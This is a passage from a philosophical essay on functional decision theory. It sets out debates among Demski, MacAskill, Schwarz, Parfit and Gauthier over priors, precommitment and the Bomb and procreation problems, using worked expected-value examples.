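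The modelled agent always does what the real one would do, so the only strategies are paying and refusing. Paying has an expected value of $0.50 (half of $2 minus half of $1), and refusing has an expected value of $0. Paying is therefore better when judged from the start of the tree, but refusing is better when judged from the tails branch alone, where CDT and EDT both recommend refusing.

Demski adds that problems like this don't need a definition of fairness, because such trees can't represent an unfair problem. The payoffs depend on the moves, and the tree can't record which theory the player follows. He admits that the method doesn't yet cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics.

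The defence depends on the link between the two choices. In a standard game tree, a player has to make the same choice at two points only if she can't tell which one she has reached. This condition holds if the predictor runs a conscious simulation of her. Game theorists then wouldn't treat the tails branch as a separate game, so even their stricter requirement would allow her to pay. The condition fails if the predictor studies her brain instead, because when she sees tails she knows that she is the real agent. Her payoff after heads would still depend on what she would have done after tails, and a standard tree can't represent that. Whoever draws the tree has to add the link as a further assumption, and this link is the subjunctive dependence that critics of FDT already question.

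### How agents come to face a problem

MacAskill's Bomb problem begins with the bomb in plain view. Demski thinks a decision problem should come with a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it, which he calls the construction. He judges agents by how well they deal with the construction, which in Bomb includes the predictor's forecast and her error rate. Some constructions cannot put certain agents into the problem. For example, if the predictor never erred, nobody could arrange for an agent who would take Left to see a bomb there. Demski thinks this can count in favour of a theory, since its followers have made a bad situation impossible.

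He concludes that the two sides mean different things by a decision problem. Suppose one agent sees a bomb because a predictor expected her to take Right, and another sees an identical bomb because a lottery put it there. Both know that Left would kill them and that Right costs $100. Under CDT and EDT, they face the same problem and should both take Right, but under FDT, they face different problems and only the second should take Right.

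Schwarz rejects this way of distinguishing problems. He thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice in it is right. History can still affect an agent's choice through what she now believes and wants. For example, she can use a predictor's record as evidence about what an opaque box contains, and she may want to repay a driver who saved her life. But if two agents agree about what each act would bring about and want the same things, Schwarz's view implies that they should choose alike.

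Demski points out that Leonard Savage's standard model of choice under uncertainty can support either choice. It favours Right if it represents only the final choice between burning and paying, and Left if it also includes the predictor and the odds from before the agent looked.

Demski's demand makes sense for someone who tests or designs agents and has to get them into the situation somehow, but it makes less sense as a condition on advice. A person who wakes up in front of the bomb with no idea how it got there can see that taking Left would kill her. But by Demski's standard, she can't rule out Left until she estimates how likely it is that somebody predicted her choice, and how accurately.

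### Hummus and avocado

MacAskill notes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the FDT paper never mentions expected utility calculated from the prior as its standard of success. He also thinks this standard gives absurd advice. Suppose a woman used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility according to her prior, but she should obviously choose hummus.

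Demski replies that the prior is for comparing policies, and a policy can depend on what the agent learns. Suppose that before tasting either sandwich, she thought there was a 70 per cent chance that she would prefer avocado. Suppose also that the sandwich she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4.

| Policy | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|
| Always choose avocado | 8.2 |
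| Always choose hummus | 5.8 |
| Choose whichever she turns out to prefer | 10 |
| Choose whichever she turns out to like less | 4 |

The best policy tells her to choose hummus once she knows that she prefers it, so the example doesn't count against UDT.

It does help to show when judging by the prior differs from using what one has learned. Let π be a policy and *x* an observation. The value of the policy is

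V(π) = Σ P(*x* | π) × U(*x*, π)

where the sum covers every possible observation. P(*x* | π) is the probability that the agent observes *x* if π is her policy, and U(*x*, π) is the utility she can then expect. With the sandwiches, her policy doesn't affect which one she will prefer, and what she gets after one discovery doesn't depend on what she would have done after the other. She can therefore find the best response to each observation separately, just as an agent who updates on evidence would.

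In Bomb, the policy changes the first factor, because an agent who would take Left hardly ever sees a bomb. In the coin bet, it changes the second, because the agent's winnings after heads depend on how she would respond to tails. In both cases, an agent who follows the best policy sometimes gives up something she could have had in order to do better in a history that she knows didn't happen. MacAskill doesn't find it compelling to judge a choice by how the agent does in possible worlds she isn't in. He adds that CDT and EDT could also do well by that measure if their defenders could choose which worlds to count. Demski's reply about sandwiches doesn't answer this objection.

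### Which prior counts

Someone who accepts Demski's standard must still say when the prior is supposed to hold. Suppose that a coin always lands the same way, and on Sunday the agent thinks heads and tails are equally likely to be that way. On Monday she learns that it always lands tails. On Tuesday the predictor tosses it and asks her for $1, explaining that he would have given her $2 if the coin always landed heads and he had expected her to pay in her present situation. Paying gains her $0.50 on average by Sunday's probabilities but loses her $1 by Monday's. Asking for the construction therefore doesn't settle whether she should pay unless someone also decides whether it starts on Sunday or Monday.

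An agent could judge her choice from an even earlier point, before she had heard of any predictor. She would then have to consider every kind of predictor she might meet, including the demon in Newcomb's Revenge, and her policy could depend on how likely she thought each one was.

Demski observes that a Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, already regards the probabilities in a decision problem as far from determinate. But a strange prior does less harm to an agent who updates, because her first guesses usually matter less as she gathers evidence. An agent who judges linked choices by her prior keeps giving the same weight to histories that her evidence has ruled out, so a bad initial guess can affect her choices for the rest of her life.

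### Parfit and Gauthier

Critics of FDT have another explanation for why taking Left looks attractive in advance. They say it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. Philosophers were arguing about this long before FDT.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discussed the self-interest theory, on which it is rational for each person to do whatever she expects to be best for herself. Some people would be worse off if they were disposed never to do what they believed would be worse for them. The agent dying in the desert is an example, since the driver leaves her there if she would see no point in paying later. Parfit argued that such cases don't refute the theory, because it doesn't imply that people should never act irrationally. It may even imply that they should make themselves irrational. In one of his examples, a man facing an armed robber takes a drug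 that makes him briefly irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence is not.

David Gauthier took the opposite view. He argued in an early article that rational people must act morally, and Parfit tried to refute him. Gauthier developed the argument at length in *Morals by Agreement* (Gauthier 1992, first published in 1986). When everyone directly maximises their own utility, the result is often worse for all of them than another outcome they could have reached. People who keep their agreements can avoid this, because others are willing to make agreements with them.

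Darwall (2022) sets out constrained maximisation, the theory Gauthier drew from this. It says that a person should keep any mutually beneficial agreement she can make in a situation like the prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise maximise her own utility. Gauthier argued that agents should accept this theory, and he took that to show it is correct. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, describes a similar argument that, because it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards others who have it, it is rational to act morally towards them once one has the disposition. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, stresses that the conclusion holds only under certain conditions and for fair cooperative schemes. McClennen's own account, resolute choice, holds that a person can rationally carry out a plan even after it has become worse for her than the alternatives.

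Yudkowsky and Soares take much the same step as Gauthier when they argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave as though one had. So Parfit's objection to Gauthier applies to them as well. Parfit argued that if the self-interest theory is correct, any theory that conflicts with it is false, even if people would do better by believing that other theory. If the self-interest theory is incorrect, he argued, the fact that it implies that people should believe another theory is no evidence that the other theory is true.

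A defender of Gauthier can reply that people choose their dispositions on their own, outside any agreement. Constrained maximisation also requires people to maximise their utility in such choices, so it can support its own adoption without relying on a false theory. This avoids the dilemma, but it doesn't explain why a theory that is worth adopting must be true. Parfit's first attempt did not convince Gauthier, and Parfit tried again in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). He noted that most writers who think self-interest always supports morality believe that moral acts are never worse for the person who does them. Gauthier conceded that they can be worse, and that the person acting can know this.

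As Darwall describes it, constrained maximisation gives less extreme advice than FDT. The agent in the desert made an agreement that benefited both sides, so she has a reason to pay the driver. The agent in Bomb has no agreement with the dead predictor, and the man in the procreation problem has none with his father, so each should maximise utility in the ordinary way. The agent in Bomb should take Right, and the man should have no child. Someone can therefore agree with Gauthier that a useful disposition sometimes makes an act rational and still not accept FDT's strangest advice.

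### Criteria of rightness and decision procedures

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill makes a related distinction between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method people use to choose. In chess, the winner is whoever checkmates the other king, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will probably lose to one who follows rules such as not bringing out the queen too early. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing and still advise people almost never to lie. Some people might even do less good if they learned that utilitarianism was true.

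According to MacAskill, CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares usually seem to recommend a procedure. They sometimes discuss how much utility followers of FDT get, sometimes how a theory performs on average if a dilemma is repeated, and sometimes how an agent does in worlds other than her own. He thinks their most common claim is that an agent who runs FDT will get the most utility over her lifetime. An act would then be right because it fits the best procedure. He compares this to rule-consequentialism, which judges acts by whether they follow the rules with the best consequences, even when breaking a rule would do more good.

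If that is what FDT is, MacAskill argues, it isn't really a rival to CDT. He also doubts that it is the best procedure for anyone to follow, because no human brain could do the calculations for every choice, and he is glad to rely on rules of thumb. Demski answers that this limit matters less if one assesses only an algorithm's output for a single input, such as the sight of the bomb.

MacAskill's alternative is global CDT, which judges dispositions as well as acts by their expected causal consequences. He thinks a person should be disposed to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas if she will play many times, if her record affects her later opportunities, or if others can tell what she is like. Defecting may still be the right act. In that case, the disposition to cooperate is rational but cooperating is not. MacAskill doesn't call this rational irrationality, because no single thing is both rational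 and irrational.

Under global CDT, a disposition is good only when having it causes something good, so whether it is good can change over time. In Bomb, it is good to be disposed to take Left before the predictor makes her forecast, but better to be disposed to take Right once the bomb is in the box. In the procreation problem, a disposition to have a child would never have caused anything good for the man, since his father chose before the man had any dispositions.

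### Binding oneself

Schwarz explains what it would mean to settle a choice in advance, using an idea from a 2004 article by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. An agent who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that will carry out a plan, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz has some sympathy for the view that ideally rational agents would have this ability. But he thinks an agent who has bound herself no longer decides anything when the boxes are in front of her. He says a rational agent can end up taking one box but can't rationally decide to take it.

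An agent who had bound herself to take Left would burn without choosing to, and by then no theory of choice could help her. An FDT agent could still take Right when she thinks about the bomb, but her reasoning leads her to take Left, so critics can fairly blame the theory for the result.

Schwarz also describes how someone might get from binding to a theory like FDT. They might think that everyone should bind themselves now to make the choices that successful agents make, whatever situation they meet. They might then think that people should choose an act because agents who do well are disposed to choose it, rather than blindly. Schwarz places FDT in this family, along with Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and the cohesive expected utility theory that Christopher Meacham considered in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Under Meacham's theory, roughly, an agent should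 do what she would have bound herself to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares list Meacham's article and a 1994 article by Gauthier among works with similar ideas. In his referee's report, Schwarz complained that they didn't mention Fisher's theory or *Morals by Agreement*, both of which he thought closely resembled FDT.

FDT differs from a theory about binding oneself because it also counts other people's choices. Suppose the man in the procreation problem ignores the fact that he exists and asks how it would have been best to bind himself. Let *q* be the probability that his father has a child. If he considers only what binding himself would cause, it can't change *q*. With a good life worth 100 and a miserable one worth 60, binding himself to have a child is worth 60*q* and binding himself to decline is worth 100*q*. He should decline. So judging by the prior isn't enough to produce FDT's bad advice.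 The man also has to suppose that his father would have chosen differently if he had. (If he treated his own binding as evidence about his father, the bad advice could return.)

### Theories that recommend their own replacement

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use, and that CDT doesn't. Suppose a follower of CDT will face Newcomb's problem with an opaque box on Friday, and on Monday someone offers her a pill that will make her take one box. If the predictor is going to study her on Tuesday, the pill raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should take it. If the predictor studied her on Sunday, the pill can only cost her $1,000, so she should refuse. CDT therefore tells her to stop using CDT, but only for predictions that haven't been made yet.

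Some defenders of CDT, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of action endorses. They find it strange to imagine people hiding decision theory textbooks from loved ones who would do worse if they learned the correct theory. They also point out that binding oneself takes foresight and can use up resources, whereas an FDT agent simply acts as she would have bound herself to act.

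Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about information. A follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes. If the predictor forecast her blindfolded choice, she would take only B and expect $990,000. With her eyes open, she would take both boxes and expect $11,000. An FDT agent expects $990,010 with her eyes open, slightly more than with a blindfold, because she can take both boxes if she sees that B is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for having learned something. A critic can answer that the follower of EDT does worse because of how the predictor responds to the way she would use the information. Similarly, a negotiator can sometimes do better if others know that she hasn't heard their threats.

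Parfit's reply to Gauthier applies here, since a theory can correctly imply that people would be better off not following it. And even if a correct theory had to recommend following it, an incorrect theory could do the same. For example, alphabetical decision theory recommends whichever option comes first alphabetically, so a follower choosing between "keep" and "replace" would keep the theory.

Demski thinks distinguishing levels of evaluation clarifies the argument for FDT without defeating it. By their own standards, CDT and EDT agents would choose to follow FDT in many later problems, while an FDT agent would choose to keep following FDT. He allows that FDT may not be the only theory with this stability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim it only for fair problems, and only as far as they know. In the blackmail case, their agent doesn't want to switch to CDT even after receiving the letter, because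 she reasons that if FDT recommended switching, she would receive more such letters. Her preference for FDT won't persuade a critic who rejects this counterfactual reasoning.

### Loyalty to one's past self

The July 2026 post that introduced Bomb* presents FDT as a theory about which commitments to keep, in an attempt to avoid the dispute about rationality. On this view, critics can still call taking Left irrational. The post describes a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who has made this commitment takes Left out of loyalty to her past self, even though she wants to live.

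The post argues that people can do this, much as someone who decides at night to get up early may do so in the morning despite not feeling like it. It grants that whether anyone could keep such a commitment in front of a real bomb is a question for psychology. Its author doesn't consider this the best account of FDT and thinks a full justification would have to answer questions about possible worlds and changing the past.

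The proposal does more to make a committed agent's behaviour understandable than to justify it. When a person breaks a promise to a friend, the friend can complain. But the agent in Bomb* made the promise to herself, and people can normally release others from promises made to them. It is hard to see why she can't release herself, especially if her past self would have been horrified by what keeping the promise now requires.

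The post also claims that its theory gives the same concrete advice as FDT. That seems true, at most, of agents who have made the commitment. A woman who has never thought about predictors has no promise to keep when she sees the bomb, so loyalty gives her no reason to take Left. FDT still recommends Left if the predictor forecast her response by working through the same reasoning she would now use. The post plays down this difference on the grounds that nobody has been predicting ordinary people accurately enough for their earlier lack of commitment to matter. That may be right in practice, but the counterexamples all involve somebody who has made predictions that accurate.

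A defender could say that she should do what she would have committed to, whether or not she actually committed to it. This view agrees with FDT again, but she would no longer be acting out of loyalty, because nobody made the commitment she would be keeping.

### Judging by the prior before one exists

The commitment view is hardest to apply to the procreation problem, because the man did not exist before his father chose. He has no past self whose commitment he could honor by having a child.

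Demski's standard requires a prior, though it isn't stated in terms of commitments. In Bomb, the agent can recall the probabilities she had before she looked into the boxes, or at least work out what they should have been. The man in the procreation problem never had probabilities about whether he would be born, so he has to invent them by removing his existence from what he now knows, and there is more than one way to do that.

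The man's father followed FDT in the same choice with probability 0.5, and would otherwise have had a child. If the man assumes that any child his father had would have been him, then having a child is worth 60 to him and declining is worth 50, as before. But before the man's conception, any child of his father's was very unlikely to be him. Let *k* be the probability that such a child would be him. The two values become 60*k* and 50*k*. If he cares only about himself, his choice stays the same, because *k* multiplies both values.

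Suppose that he also cares a little about his father, whose life would have been worth 100 without a child and 60 with one. Let *w* be the weight he gives to his father's life compared with his own. If FDT recommended declining, there is a 0.5 probability that his father would have been 40 better off, which adds 20*w* to the value of declining. The man should therefore have a child only if 10*k* is greater than 20*w*, that is, if *w* is less than half of *k*.

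| Probability that the father's child would be him | FDT recommends having a child if the weight on his father's life is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| One in a million | One in two million |

If *k* is 1, a son who cares about his father a third as much as about himself should have a child. If *k* is one in a million, he should decline even if he cares about his father only slightly. Schwarz's description of the case doesn't determine which value the son should use, and neither does asking for the prior that defines the problem.

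Demski's demand for a construction faces the same difficulty. To test a policy for Bomb, someone could describe a trillion trillion agents who all exist before the predictor makes any forecasts. Each could consider the odds and agree that a policy of taking Left was in her own interest. In the procreation problem, the construction must also determine which agents exist. Under a policy of declining, some of the people the policy is supposed to benefit are never born, and those who are born can see that declining would give them a better life.
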